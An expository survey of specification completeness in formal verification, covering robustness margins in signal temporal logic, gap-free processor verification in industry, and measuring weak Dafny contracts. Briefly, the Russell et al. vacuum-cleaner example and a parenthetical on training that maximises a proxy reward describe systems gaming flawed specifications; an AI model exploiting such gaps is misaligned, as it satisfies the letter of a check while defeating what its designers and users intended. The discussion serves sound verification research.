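# Specification completeness: whether formal properties can capture what a designer intends

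## What a specification, a gap and a robustness margin are

A formal specification is a set of mathematically stated properties that a system must satisfy. Engineers write one where testing alone would leave too much unchecked, such as for the circuits of a processor, the core of an operating system or the software that keeps aircraft apart. A property might require a car to stay at least 2 m behind the car in front, or a memory chip to answer every request within ten clock cycles. Because the properties are mathematical, a computer can check whether a recorded run of the system satisfies them and, for some designs, prove that every possible run does.

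Such a proof covers only the properties that somebody wrote down. Specification completeness is the question of whether those properties capture everything the designer intends, or whether some behaviour could satisfy all of them and the designer would still reject it. A robustness margin is the largest disturbance a system can take before one of its specified properties fails, so even a large margin may not protect anyone if those properties are the wrong ones.

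*Is a formal specification complete?*, a University of Cambridge lecture note by Greaves, describes a complete specification as one that sets out all allowable behaviours and prohibits the rest. Most formal definitions fall short of that. A list of assertions, Greaves writes, may "still allow all sorts of behaviours that the designer knows are wrong". The designer can keep adding assertions but cannot tell from the list when to stop.

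### Verification and validation

Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether that specification was the right one. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) phrase these as two questions in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*: "Did I build the system right?" and "Did I build the right system?"

A verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions A, then the behaviour satisfies requirements B". For the car, B might be the 2 m rule, and A might include that the car in front never brakes harder than 6 m/s² and that the distance sensor errs by at most 10 cm. Russell and colleagues point out that a verified system can disappoint in two ways. A may be false in the real world, so the theorem doesn't apply, or the system may satisfy B but people dislike the result because B was not what they meant.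 Their example of the second is a robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can also empty its container onto the floor, it will repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. The requirement should have been about how clean the floor is.

"A implies B" is equivalent to "not A, or B", so if the assumption A is false, the theorem holds whatever the system does. If the car in front brakes at 6.1 m/s² instead of the assumed 6, the proof guarantees nothing, although a sensible design would probably lose only a few centimetres. *A Science of CPS Robustness*, a presentation on cyber-physical systems (machinery under software control), starts from this problem. It proposes a logic with five truth values, one for true and four for degrees of false, in which small violations of A should lead to only small violations of B.

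If B is wrong, there is no comparable remedy within logic. Proving that B leads to good behaviour would require a formal statement of good behaviour, and as Russell and colleagues observe, nobody has formalised "beneficial" or "desirable" separately from B. Such a formalisation would be a second specification, and one could again ask whether it captures what the designer intends.

### Specified and intended behaviour

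A behaviour is one complete run of the system and its surroundings. For the car, it consists of the distance ahead, the speeds of both cars and anything else of interest at every moment of the run. Let S be the set of behaviours that the specification admits, and I the set that the designer would accept, whether or not anyone has written them down. The gap is S minus I, the behaviours that the specification admits but the designer would not accept. A specification is complete if it has no gap, meaning that S lies within I.

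Both of the disappointments above put behaviours into the gap. The vacuum cleaner that recycles its dirt is in the gap because B was wrong. S also contains every run in which A fails, including those where the car in front brakes too hard and a collision follows. A related problem is a vacuous property, which holds only because the situation it describes never arises. For example, "whenever the emergency brake engages, the car stops within 40 m" is true of a car whose emergency brake never engages.

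A specification can also err the other way and forbid behaviour that the designer would accept. For example, "Never cross the centre line" rules out steering round a fallen tree. Such an error can be serious, and can make a specification impossible to satisfy, but people tend to discover it because the check fails and someone looks at the offending run and finds nothing wrong with it. A behaviour in the gap passes the check, so nobody has a reason to look. Nobody can compute the gap directly either, because I consists mostly of judgements that the designer has never had occasion to make. People can only find members of the gap one at a time, or compare S with some written stand-in for I.

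The technical literature mostly uses "sound" and "complete" for something other than whether a specification captures what the designer intends. Papers on program verification usually measure a specification against a program. The specification is sound if the program satisfies it, and complete if it allows only what the program would do. This is completeness relative to a reference, the program, which may itself be wrong. Papers on temporal logic apply the same words to a scoring rule. *Optimizing Demonstrated Robot Manipulation Skills for Temporal Logic Constraints* (Dhonthi, Schillinger and colleagues, 2022) calls its score sound because it is positive exactly when the robot's motion satisfies the formula, whether or not the formula is the right one.

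### The margin of a behaviour

A yes-or-no check gives the same result whether a run barely satisfies a specification or satisfies it by a wide margin. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, illustrate this with two signals that satisfy the same rule: after any drop below −10, the value must rise above 10 within two time units. One signal only just satisfies it, and a little noise is enough to make it fail. They define the distance between two signals as the largest difference between them at any moment, and the robustness degree of a satisfying signal as its distance to the set of signals that violate the formula. Any signal whose distance from the satisfying signal is less than its robustness degree also satisfies the formula.

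The same definition works for any set of behaviours with a distance on it. The margin of a behaviour x against S, written m(x, S), is the distance from x to the nearest behaviour outside S. The margin against the intention, m(x, I), is the distance to the nearest behaviour outside I. Engineers can often compute m(x, S), but they care about m(x, I).

In practice the computation usually runs through signal temporal logic, a language for properties of quantities that vary over time, which *Temporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) credits to a 2004 paper by Maler and Nickovic. A formula starts from comparisons such as "distance > 2" and combines them with "not", "and", "or" and operators that range over an interval of time. Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, state the standard scoring rules, which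 come to this:

| Formula | Robustness degree |
|---|---|
| distance > 2 | distance − 2 |
| not P | the degree of P with its sign reversed |
| P and Q | the smaller of the two degrees |
| P or Q | the larger of the two degrees |
| always P, over an interval | the smallest degree of P in the interval |
| eventually P, over an interval | the largest degree of P in the interval |

*Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Aksaray, Jones and colleagues, 2016) describes a ten-minute mission in which a signal must visit the band between 5 and 6 and the band between 1 and 2 every three minutes. One signal scores 0.35, so it satisfies the formula and would still satisfy it under any disturbance smaller than 0.35. Another misses a visit and scores −1. No signal could score above 0.5, the distance from the middle of a band to its edge.

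A degree of exactly zero does not show whether the formula holds. *Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes* (Renganathan, 2026) gives the example of "x is at least 5" at x = 5, where the formula and its negation both score zero but only the formula is true. The computed degree can also be smaller than the true distance, as Fainekos and Pappas prove. For example, every number satisfies "x is at most 5, or x is at least 4", so no disturbance could make it false, but the rules give a degree of 0.5 at x = 4.5.

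Because "and" takes the minimum, adding a property to a specification can never raise the degree. So if the designer forgets a property, the degree will be at least as high as it should be, and leaving out the one property that a system violates can give a failing run a comfortable margin.

This depends on taking the minimum. *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) proposes averages instead, so that the score reflects every requirement a run satisfies well, not only the one it satisfies least well. Under an average, adding a property that the run satisfies easily can raise the score. A high average is therefore even weaker evidence than a high minimum that the list of properties is long enough.

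The number also depends on the units. Suppose a car never comes closer than 9 m and never exceeds 25 m/s, and the specification requires more than 2 m and less than 30 m/s. The degrees are 7 for distance and 5 for speed, so the run scores 5 and speed is the critical property. If speed is measured in km/h instead, the limit is 108 and the car's top speed is 90, so the speed property scores 18. For the same drive, the run then scores 7 and distance is critical. The 2019 proposal normalises its scores for this reason, which makes them comparable, but somebody still has to choose the scales.

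Defining a margin also means choosing which kind of disturbance it measures. If a train must be at a platform at some moment between 12:00 and 12:05, and it stops at the platform's exact centre one second before 12:05, it has a large margin in space but almost none in time. Schön and Lindemann (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Tasks using Multi-Objective Reasoning*, formally define both kinds and argue that reporting the two margins separately is too optimistic, because a run that survives either disturbance alone may fail when both occur together. They instead report the set of combinations that the run can survive.

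Some intentions cannot be expressed in the chosen specification language. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (Stoller, Lin and colleagues, 2025) notes that ordinary signal temporal logic cannot express the total time for which a condition holds within an interval. A designer who means "the pump may run dry for at most ten seconds in all" has to specify a different property or extend the logic, as the paper does.

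### When a margin carries over to the intention

An engineer who knows m(x, S) can draw conclusions about m(x, I) using only the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route.

If a specification is complete, S lies within I, so every behaviour outside I is also outside S. The nearest behaviour outside I therefore cannot be closer to x than the nearest behaviour outside S, and m(x, I) is at least m(x, S). The margin against the specification is thus a lower bound on the margin against the intention, as people who quote such a margin hope.

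Suppose S has a gap. Each unintended behaviour in the gap has its own margin against S. Let the depth of the gap, D, be the least upper bound of these margins. (Fainekos and Pappas use "depth" for the distance of a single point from the edge of a set; here it describes the whole gap.) Take a behaviour x whose margin m against S is greater than D.

1. Since m is positive, x lies in S. If x were in the gap, its margin could be at most D. So x is intended.
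2. Let z be any unintended behaviour. If z lies outside S, its distance from x is at least m, by the definition of the margin.
3. If z lies in the gap, some behaviour w outside S lies within D of z, or as little beyond D as one likes. The way from x to w through z is at least m long, and the second leg accounts for no more than D of it. So the distance from x to z is at least m − D.
4. In both cases z is at least m − D away, and hence m(x, I) is at least m − D.

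This transfer condition is weaker than completeness. A specification with a shallow gap still protects any behaviour whose margin exceeds D, though D must be subtracted from that margin. If D has no upper limit, no margin is large enough to show that the behaviour meets the intention.

In the car example, the specification S requires at least 2 m to the car in front, but the designer's intention I was 5 m. The gap consists of the runs whose smallest distance is at least 2 m but less than 5 m. Their margins against S range from 0 up to, but not including, 3, so D is 3. A run whose smallest distance is 9 m has margin 7 against S, which is above D, and it satisfies I with margin 7 − 3 = 4. A run whose smallest distance is 4 m has margin 2 against S, which is below D, and it violates I.

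Suppose instead that 2 m was right but the designer left out another property, that the car must not stop in a moving lane. A car that has halted 100 m back violates the intention but has a margin of 98 against S, and one that has halted 1,000 m back has a margin of 998. The depth D therefore has no limit, and a larger margin is not evidence of better driving. If the sensor cannot register more than 200 m, D becomes 198, but no run can have a margin above 198, so the transfer condition never applies. A large margin also doesn't show that an intended run is far from violating the intention. A car moving at 0.1 m/s, 100 m back, has a margin of 98, but slowing by 0.1 m/s would stop it and take it out of I.

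The two omissions look equally innocent on paper. In the first, the specification constrains the right quantity with the wrong threshold, and the gap is as deep as the error in the threshold. In the second, it leaves a relevant quantity out altogether, and then an unintended behaviour can sit as far inside S as any behaviour can. (The certified radii of image classifiers raise the same issue in a distance between images, and training that maximises a proxy reward actively seeks out high scores, intended or not.)

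False assumptions can also make a gap deep. Under the scoring rules, the score of "A implies B" is the larger of the scores of "not A" and B. Suppose A is the assumption that the car in front brakes at no more than 6 m/s². If that car brakes at 9 m/s², "not A" scores 3, so the whole formula scores at least 3 even if the cars collide. A larger violation of the assumption raises this minimum.

The computed degree tends to fall short of the true distance. In the condition, underestimating m is harmless because it errs towards caution, but underestimating D is dangerous because it makes the gap look shallower than it is.

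### Distances between formulas

To use the condition, one needs D, and to find D, someone must write down at least an approximation of I. The nearest published results compare two written formulas. *Metrics for Signal Temporal Logic Formulae* (Madsen, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2018) defines two distances between formulas of signal temporal logic. The first, the Pompeiu–Hausdorff distance, is the amount by which one must enlarge each formula's set of satisfying signals for it to cover the other's. The second measures how much of the two sets does not overlap. If one formula requires a signal to stay between 0.2 and 0.4 and another requires it to stay between 0.2 and 0.44, the first distance is 0.04.

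One of their corollaries is false as stated. According to it, a signal that satisfies a formula with degree at least ε also satisfies every formula within Pompeiu–Hausdorff distance ε of that formula. Suppose the first formula requires a value between 0 and 1, and the second requires a value between 0 and 0.4 or between 0.6 and 1. Every value that the first allows is within 0.1 of one that the second allows, so the distance is 0.1. The value 0.5 satisfies the first formula with degree 0.5, five times what the corollary requires, but violates the second.

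A hole in the middle of a set barely changes the distance between the satisfying sets, however deep inside the set the hole lies. The relevant distance, D, is between the violating sets. It is the directed distance from the behaviours outside I to the behaviours outside S, meaning the furthest that any unintended behaviour lies from a violation of the specification. In the example D is 0.5, and a margin of 0.5 does not exceed it. Another inequality from Madsen and colleagues does include the negations. It bounds the difference between a signal's two degrees by the distance between the formulas plus the distance between their negations. Here the degrees are 0.5 and −0.1, so the difference is 0.6, which equals the bound of 0.1 + 0.5.

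The same paper gives a small real example of a specification that fails to capture what its designers intended. The team wanted a genetic circuit in *E. coli* bacteria that could produce a low output of a fluorescent protein under some conditions and a high output under others. "Low and high" is impossible, since one output cannot have two values at once. "Low or high" is easily satisfied by a circuit that can only produce low output. Statistical model checking of the "or" formula gave this inflexible circuit a satisfaction likelihood of 1.0 and the flexible one 0.83. The designers had to notice this problem before distances could help. They then treated the desired behaviour as the union of the two regions and measured each circuit's distance from it. The flexible circuit was closer on both measures, at 0 against 0.067 and at 0.304 against 0.636.

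Renganathan has since introduced another distance between temporal formulas and uses it to study how robustness values change as a formula's thresholds and time intervals shift. This approach is better suited to analyzing a wrong threshold than a missing property, and in either case both formulas must already exist.

### The largest disturbance a controller can take

The margin described so far applies to a single run, but an engineer usually wants one for a whole controller, covering every run it might produce. *Specification-aware Robustness Margins for Symbolic Controllers* (Ait Si, Girard and Saoud, 2026) computes this margin for four kinds of specification: staying in a safe set, reaching a target, reaching a target and staying there, and returning to a target again and again.

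Their method divides the possible states into a finite grid of cells. For the safety case, an algorithm starts with every pairing of a cell and a control input, discards those from which the system might leave the safe set, and repeats until there are none left to discard. The controller then chooses from the remaining pairings. For each one, the method computes how far the region that the system could occupy one step later can expand before it extends beyond the remaining cells. That amount is the margin for that state and input. Ait Si and colleagues prove that if the disturbance stays below the margin everywhere, the algorithm would have produced the same controller for the disturbed system, so the guarantee still holds. If the disturbance exceeds the margin anywhere, at least one step of the calculation changes and the proof no longer applies, though the system may still meet the specification.

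They tested it on a double integrator, a standard model in which the control input sets an acceleration, with position kept between 0 and 6 and velocity between −6 and 6. The margins ranged from 0 at the edge of the safe region to 1.5, and the largest were 6 to 54 times the largest from their earlier method, which did not take the specification into account. Part of that difference comes from the grid's resolution. With three control inputs, increasing the grid from 1,600 cells to 12,800 raised the new method's largest margin from 0.899 to 1.5 and cut the old one's from 0.118 to 0.031, although the system and safe set were unchanged. In a second test, a simulated mobile robot had to keep returning to a region while avoiding two obstacles. It did so under the largest disturbance within the margins, but hit an obstacle when the disturbance exceeded them.

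The calculation takes as given the model of the system, the controller and the specification, which the paper defines as a set of admissible trajectories. That set is S, and the calculation does not use I. The paper's definition of "reach a target" places no requirement on what happens after arrival. A robot that reaches its charging station and then rolls down the stairs satisfies it with the same margin as a robot that stays at the station.

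## Processor designs: property sets proved to have no gaps

Hardware engineers have come closest to a mechanical test of whether a list of properties has gaps. They had good reason to want one, because mistakes in silicon are expensive to correct. In *Complete Functional Verification*, a doctoral thesis on digital circuits, Bormann (2009) put verification at about 70% of the development cost of a custom chip. Even so, the average project had to replace its production masks 1.7 times, at a cost of about a million euros.

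Engineers usually check formal properties with a model checker, a program that tests them in every state a circuit can reach. If a property fails, the tool outputs a run that violates it. If all the properties hold, most tools stop there. *Have I Written Enough Properties?* (Katz, Grumberg and Geist, 1999) presents a method for checking whether those properties are enough. The method builds the most permissive system that satisfies the specification and compares it with the circuit. If that system can enter a state that the circuit cannot, the specification allows behaviour that the circuit never shows. For a circuit that shares a printer between two users, this might be a state in which both hold the printer at once.

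Completeness here is relative to the circuit, and the standard is very strict. Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi object in *Coverage Metrics for Temporal Logic Model Checking* that a circuit passes only if it matches the permissive system step for step, whereas engineers want specifications to be much more abstract than circuits. A designer who doesn't care what value a data line carries between transfers would still have to specify it.

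### Vacuity and coverage

Vacuity detection, a more modest check, replaces one part of a property with "true", then with "false", and checks the property again each time. If the property holds both times, that part did not affect the result and the property is vacuous, like the earlier one about an emergency brake that never engages.

*Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) quotes researchers at IBM's Haifa laboratory, who found that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first runs on a new design. In their experience, such passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment. *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, cites studies in which engineers did not consider every vacuity a problem. Vacuity checks examine only the properties that have already been written.

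Mutation can reveal a missing one. Consider a circuit with one input, "request", and one output, "acknowledge". A one-bit register stores the request in each clock cycle and outputs it in the next. The engineer has proved two properties:

1. If there is a request in one cycle, acknowledge is 1 in the next.
2. In the first cycle after a reset, acknowledge is 0.

Now change the circuit in three ways and check both properties again.

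| Change to the circuit | Property 1 | Property 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The register always stores 0 | fails | holds |
| The register starts at 1 | holds | fails |
| The register always stores 1 | holds | holds |

The third circuit acknowledges requests that nobody made, and neither property rules this out, so coverage is two out of three. The undetected change shows that a third property is needed. If there is no request in one cycle, acknowledge must be 0 in the next. With this property added, all three changes cause a failure.

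In 1999, Hoskote and colleagues introduced a version of this that flips the value of one signal in one state. Chockler and colleagues added changes that hold a signal at 0 or 1 throughout the circuit. They also excluded changes to inputs, since the environment sets those.

Deleting part of a circuit only removes behaviours, so any property that held for all of the circuit's behaviours still holds, and the deletion would go unnoticed. In *Coverage Metrics for Formal Verification* (2003), the same three researchers therefore check whether the deletion has made the property vacuous. Their example requires every grant to a first user to be followed by a grant to a second. If the state that grants access to the first user is deleted, the property holds only vacuously, because that user never receives a grant, and this shows that the property concerned the deleted state.

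Coverage figures help find holes, but a high figure does not establish completeness. Bormann points out that mutation guarantees nothing about errors that nobody injected. Mutation also only changes circuitry that exists, so if the designer forgot to build a time-out, it will not reveal that the specification lacks one too. *A Semi-Formal Verification Methodology for Efficient Configuration Coverage* (2024) nevertheless treats coverage as a measure of completeness. It concludes that significant oversights are very unlikely for a data bus interface with seven assertions and 14 checks that particular situations can occur. Coverage supports that conclusion only for oversights that would show up as unchecked code.

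### The two-circuit test

By Bormann's criterion, a set of properties is complete if any two circuits that satisfy all of them must always produce the same outputs when given the same inputs. The criterion does not refer to the actual circuit. Claessen arrived at a similar criterion independently.

Properties 1 and 2 fail this test. The original circuit and the one whose register always stores 1 both satisfy them, but if no requests arrive for three cycles, the original outputs 0, 0, 0 and the other outputs 0, 1, 1. Adding property 3 removes the difference, because the three properties together determine the output in every cycle.

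For a large circuit, a direct test of this kind takes far too much computation. Bormann makes it manageable by requiring each property to describe one operation, a self-contained piece of work that lasts a few clock cycles, such as executing an instruction or transferring data over a bus. An operation property begins with a start state and a condition on the inputs. If both hold, the outputs must follow a given pattern and the circuit must reach a given end state, where the next operation begins.

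One of Bormann's examples is an interface between a processor and a memory chip whose cells form rows. The interface must open a row before reading from it. Suppose the processor requests data in cycle t from a row other than the open one. The operation property requires the interface to close the old row at t+1, open the new one at t+3 and send the read command at t+5. At t+8 it must return the data and signal that it is ready. At t+9 a register must hold the number of the new row, and the next operation can start.

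The completeness checker then tests whether such properties link up from reset onward:

1. One property describes the circuit's behaviour after a reset. The checker tests whether it fixes the outputs, so that every chain of operations has a definite beginning.
2. For each operation, the checker takes all the operations that may follow it and tests whether their starting conditions together cover every input that the environment can produce. A failure reveals a situation for which nobody has written a property.
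3. The checker considers two circuits that have just performed the same operation on the same inputs. If a particular operation can follow in one, it must be able to follow in the other. This fails if, for example, a counter decides which operation comes next but the previous property leaves the counter's value open.
4. Each operation must fix the outputs during its own span of cycles, along with any stored value that later operations use. The spans of successive operations must also join up without leaving a cycle unchecked.

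If all the tests pass, then by induction every permitted input sequence has a chain of operations, and that chain allows only one output sequence. A separate proof shows that the real circuit satisfies each property.

In the small example, property 2 describes the reset and property 1 is an operation lasting one cycle. The second test fails because no operation starts in a cycle without a request. Property 3 adds an operation for those cycles.

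The properties for the memory interface have a less obvious gap if the engineer forgets to require that the register holds the number of the new row. They then do not determine whether the next request is for the open row or a different one, so a faulty circuit that corrupts the register could satisfy them while accessing the wrong row. Simulation would rarely catch this, because the corrupted number usually just causes an unnecessary change of row and the interface still returns the right data. An error appears only if the next request happens to match the corrupted number. The completeness checker finds the missing condition without depending on that coincidence.

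### Use in industry

Bormann reports that Siemens, Infineon and other companies had used the method or its less mature predecessors since 1999. They applied it to TriCore2, a 32-bit processor for cars, as well as to memory controllers, bus interfaces and telecommunications equipment, among other circuits. The largest module had well over 100,000 lines of code. Experienced engineers usually verified 2,000 to 4,000 lines per person-month, and the record was 8,000. At the usual rate, 100,000 lines would take 25 to 50 person-months. In a later presentation, Bormann estimates that becoming an expert may take two years.

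The thesis summary states that once the checker was satisfied, "no further bugs were found in the verified modules". The main text is more cautious, reporting that almost all the circuits worked properly after manufacture but that a few projects overlooked faults. In some, the engineers had written constraints that excluded inputs that could occur, and in others they had described the expected outputs too loosely. Bormann attributes these cases to human error in applying the method. That is a reasonable defence of the algorithm, but a customer also relies on the people who apply it. The thesis does not count the projects or the missed faults. OneSpin Solutions, Bormann's employer, sold the method under the name "Gap Free Verification".

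*Complete Formal Verification of a Family of Automotive DSPs*, by Baranowski and Trunzer, is therefore valuable as a customer's account. It describes how Bosch applied the method to five signal processors for cars, each with about 20,000 lines of code. Three engineers, two of them new to complete verification, did the work in seven person-months, including time to write the software that generated most of the properties from a table of instructions. They found nine bugs that simulation had missed, eight of them in all five designs. Most of the bugs occurred only in rare situations but posed a potential safety risk.

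The team also found about 60 problems in the specification, mostly gaps such as an instruction with an incomplete condition or no stated result. I expect finding such problems to justify much of the effort of the completeness check, since it can run on the table before anyone has built a circuit.

The method requires strictly structured properties, and Busch writes in *Qualification of Formal Properties for Productive Automotive Microcontroller Verification* that at Infineon these are "not always feasible within project schedules". Busch measured coverage by mutation instead, which was also slow. With 10,000 places to change, 100 properties and five minutes per proof, trying every combination would take almost ten years. Busch reduced this to between 4 and 17 days for each of three modules by choosing the combinations carefully and running about five checks in parallel. On the largest module,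 one of the two tools had covered about 80% of the code when Busch stopped it after a week.

### Generating the properties

Later work has tried to reduce the manual effort. *Gap-free Processor Verification by S2QED and Property Generation* (Devarajegowda, Fadiheh and colleagues, 2020) extends a technique that compares two copies of a processor. Both copies execute the same instruction, one with an otherwise empty pipeline and the other with arbitrary instructions around it, and the results must agree. This exposes bugs that appear only when instructions interact, without requiring engineers to describe stalls, exceptions and speculation separately. But if an instruction is wrong in every context, both copies produce the same wrong result, so the paper adds simple properties that a program can generate from a model of the instruction set. It demonstrates the method on a RISC-V processor with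 a five-stage pipeline.

*Generation Of A Complete Set Of Properties* (2020) derives properties from the circuit and tests whether the specification implies them. If the specification does not imply a property, the simplest remedy is to add it. But if the circuit ought not to have that property, the property reveals a bug. Someone who knows what the circuit is for has to decide whether the circuit should have the property.

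In 2025 and 2026, researchers also used large language models to draft assertions from written specifications and circuit code. This makes assertions easier to produce, but a model that works from the code can write assertions that require a bug's behavior. A long list of assertions can also be incomplete. Bormann observed that assertions about local details of the code verify little, even when there are thousands of them. The two-circuit test applies to any list of properties, whether a person or a model wrote it.

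### What a gap-free set leaves open

A property set that passes the two-circuit test allows only one output for each valid input, which makes it a strong specification. That output may still be wrong. If the designer and the verification engineer misread a requirement in the same way, the circuit can satisfy a complete set of properties and still do the wrong thing. Bormann lists this as a kind of bug that both simulation and complete verification miss.

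The result also depends on the environment constraints. At Bosch, these limited the processor to valid programs, for instance ones that only use registers that exist. Baranowski and Trunzer reused the constraints as checks during simulation and found a bug in the first piece of application software. The program broke an assumption the proof depended on, and the engineers could correct it because they kept checking that assumption after the proof was finished.

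Finally, someone has to list which outputs matter and when. For the memory interface, Bormann requires the command signal to have a definite value in every cycle, but the write data only when the interface issues a write command, because the memory chip ignores the data at other times. A proof of completeness covers only the outputs and times on that list.

Spectre, a family of attacks that researchers disclosed in January 2018, exploits such an effect. To save time, a processor guesses which way a program will branch and starts executing the instructions that would follow. If the guess was wrong, it discards their results, but any data they loaded into the cache, a small fast memory, stays there. An attacker can make the choice of data depend on a secret, then time later memory accesses to find out what the cache contains.

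A processor can leak passwords and still leave its registers and main memory exactly as the instruction set prescribes. A property set that covers only registers and main memory can therefore be complete and hold for such a processor. Requiring a margin would not help either, because the transfer condition offers no protection when a leaking run satisfies every property by as wide a margin as a harmless one.

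Adding timing to the list of outputs does not rule out information leaks. Bormann's properties already fix the memory interface's outputs cycle by cycle. A read from the open row finishes sooner than a read from another row because it skips the closing and opening commands. A program that shares the memory could time its own reads and learn something about which rows another program has been using. The properties specify this timing difference precisely, and the proof confirms that the circuit has it.

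The designer would want the timing not to depend on the secret. Showing a dependence takes two runs with different secrets, so no single run can violate this requirement. The definition of a gap as a set of single behaviours therefore doesn't cover it, and a check for it has to compare pairs of runs.

Several of the researchers who developed S2QED introduced such a check for processors in 2019, called unique program execution checking. Two copies of a processor run the same program and differ only in a secret that the program has no right to read. The processor leaks if the secret can change anything the program observes, including the clock cycle in which an event happens. The researchers used the method to find a new kind of leak in a modified version of RocketChip, an open-source processor that executes instructions in order and is much simpler than the processors in which Spectre first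 appeared. Users of the method still have to specify what is secret and what an attacker can observe. A proof about clock cycles does not cover an attacker who measures the chip's power consumption.

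## Small verified programs: measuring what their specifications leave open

The two-circuit test has a counterpart in software. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. Each Dafny method, a named piece of code that other code can call, has a specification called a contract. The contract's precondition limits which inputs callers may supply, and its postcondition states what must be true of the output. The verifier tries to prove that on every valid input the method finishes with an output that meets the postcondition. When one method calls another, the proof uses only the called method's contract, not its code.

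For the Dafny-Synthesis benchmark, GPT-4 wrote a method to return the elements that two arrays have in common. Its postcondition says that the result has no duplicates and that "x is in the result" implies "x is in both arrays". Dafny verifies the method. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) shows that the proof still succeeds without the lines that add elements to the result. The method then always returns an empty list, which satisfies the postcondition because it has no elements that could violate it. The postcondition should have used "if and only if", so that every element common to both arrays must also be in the result.

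The benchmark's human reviewers had labelled this contract strong. In *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, Lahiri (2024) tested it on the arrays [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10]. The contract accepted a result containing only 4, although 5 also belongs in the result.

### Certificates of strength and weakness

Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, replace such labels with evidence that anyone can recheck. For each valid input x, let A(x) be the set of outputs that the postcondition allows. They then define four kinds of specification:

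- strong: valid inputs exist, and A(x) contains exactly one output for each of them
- weak: A(x) contains more than one output for some valid input
- vacuous: no input meets the precondition
- infeasible: A(x) is empty for some valid input, so no program can meet the contract

Like Bormann's criterion for circuits, these definitions do not refer to the code. They assume that methods are deterministic.

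To prove strength, DafnyCert generates a short piece of code called a harness, which calls the method twice on equal inputs and has the postcondition that the two outputs are equal. The proof can use only the method's contract, so it must hold for any two outputs the contract allows. It therefore succeeds only if the contract never allows two different outputs for the same input. Access to the method's code would make the proof trivial, because a deterministic method always gives the same output for the same input.

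A failed proof does not establish that a specification is weak. One method in the benchmark adds up neighbouring elements of a sequence, and its contract fixes the output's length and every element, so only one output is possible. The proof still fails at first, because Dafny does not automatically prove that two sequences with the same length and the same elements are equal. Dafny verifies the harness after someone adds a few lines that spell this out.

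A vacuous contract, whose preconditions no input can meet, would also pass the harness, because any claim about all valid inputs is true when there are none. The tool therefore adds the statement "false" at the end and rejects the certificate if Dafny can prove it. Dafny can miss a contradiction, so Silva and colleagues still have to assume that the contracts they certify as strong have preconditions that can be met.

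A certificate of weakness is a second program that verifies against the same contract, together with a valid input on which the two programs give different outputs. One method in the dataset takes the heights of a ladder's rungs and the largest step a climber can take, and should return the smallest number of rungs to add so that the climber can reach the top. Its postcondition requires only that the result be at least 0, so when DafnyCert replaced the whole method with a line that returns 0, the new program verified. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a largest step of 1, the original program returns 462 and the replacement returns 0.

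A robustness margin would not expose this gap. Signal temporal logic scores "result ≥ 0" by the value of the result, so the correct answer scores 462, a wrong answer of 10,000 scores 10,000, and larger wrong answers score higher without limit.

DafnyCert finds the second program by making small changes to the original, keeping the versions that still verify, and running them and the original on up to 200 valid inputs. The crudest change replaces the whole method with default values such as 0. It alone exposed 69% of the 431 weak specifications in one sample, so most of these specifications would accept a program that does no work.

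The tool certified 3,570 of 3,910 methods automatically. For the rest, an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 336 certificates for about $90 in total, and the researchers wrote four by hand. A separate validator rechecked every certificate, so nobody has to trust the agent. Of the specifications, 3,323 were weak and 587 were strong.

That means 85% were weak, but this is not an estimate for verified software in general. Most of the methods come from VeriEquivBench, a set of programming puzzles. For each puzzle, a language model had to write one strong and one weak specification. In Dafny-Synthesis, 51 of 218 were weak.

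Of the 359 specifications that VeriEquivBench labels strong in files with a single method, 252 (70.2%) are weak. Human labels were wrong much less often. Of the 185 specifications that Dafny-Synthesis labels strong, 19 (10.3%) are weak.

VeriEquivBench also labels 88 strong specifications as weak, out of 1,175 single-method specifications with that label. Two of the researchers compared ten of the 88 with their task descriptions, and all ten matched. For five of those ten tasks, the specification labelled strong had no postcondition. The labels recorded which step of the benchmark's procedure had produced each specification, and nobody had checked whether the step did what its name suggested.

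### Grading a contract

A certificate of weakness does not distinguish a contract as loose as "result ≥ 0" from one that misses only one corner case. Other tools are designed to measure how much a contract leaves open.

MutDafny applies the mutation method that engineers use on circuits to programs. It makes one small change to a program at a time and scores the contract by the share of changed programs that fail to verify. Amaral and colleagues generated 118,458 changed programs from 794 originals, and the average score was 82%. They then spent eight hours examining 284 of the changed programs that still verified. Of these, 77 led them to five weak specifications, 157 behaved exactly like the original, and 50 remained unclear. One of the weak specifications was for a method that inserts a value into a binary search tree. It required the output to be a valid search tree but not to contain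 the new value, so a method that returns the old tree unchanged would pass.

A sound contract gets a lower score when some of the changed programs behave like the original. A weak contract can also score 100% if no single small change produces another program that satisfies it. Silva and colleagues found both errors among 324 methods that DafnyCert could score but not certify automatically. Of the 72 strong specifications, 61 scored below 100%, while 21 of the 252 weak ones scored 100%. These methods are difficult cases because the sample excludes those DafnyCert could certify automatically, but they are also the ones for which someone would need the score.

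IronSpec, a tool that Goldweber and colleagues introduced in 2024, makes a program's contract stricter without changing the program, then checks whether the program still verifies. If it does, the original contract was weaker than it could have been. But a program can satisfy a stricter contract by accident. For example, it may return common elements in ascending order even if nobody wanted them sorted. According to Amaral and colleagues, this technique exposed two faults in 14 methods. Silva and colleagues report that IronSpec found ten specification bugs in six verified systems by combining the technique with sanity checks and proofs. Such omissions also occur well outside benchmark problems. The specification of IronFleet, a verified distributed system, did not require each request to take effect exactly once.

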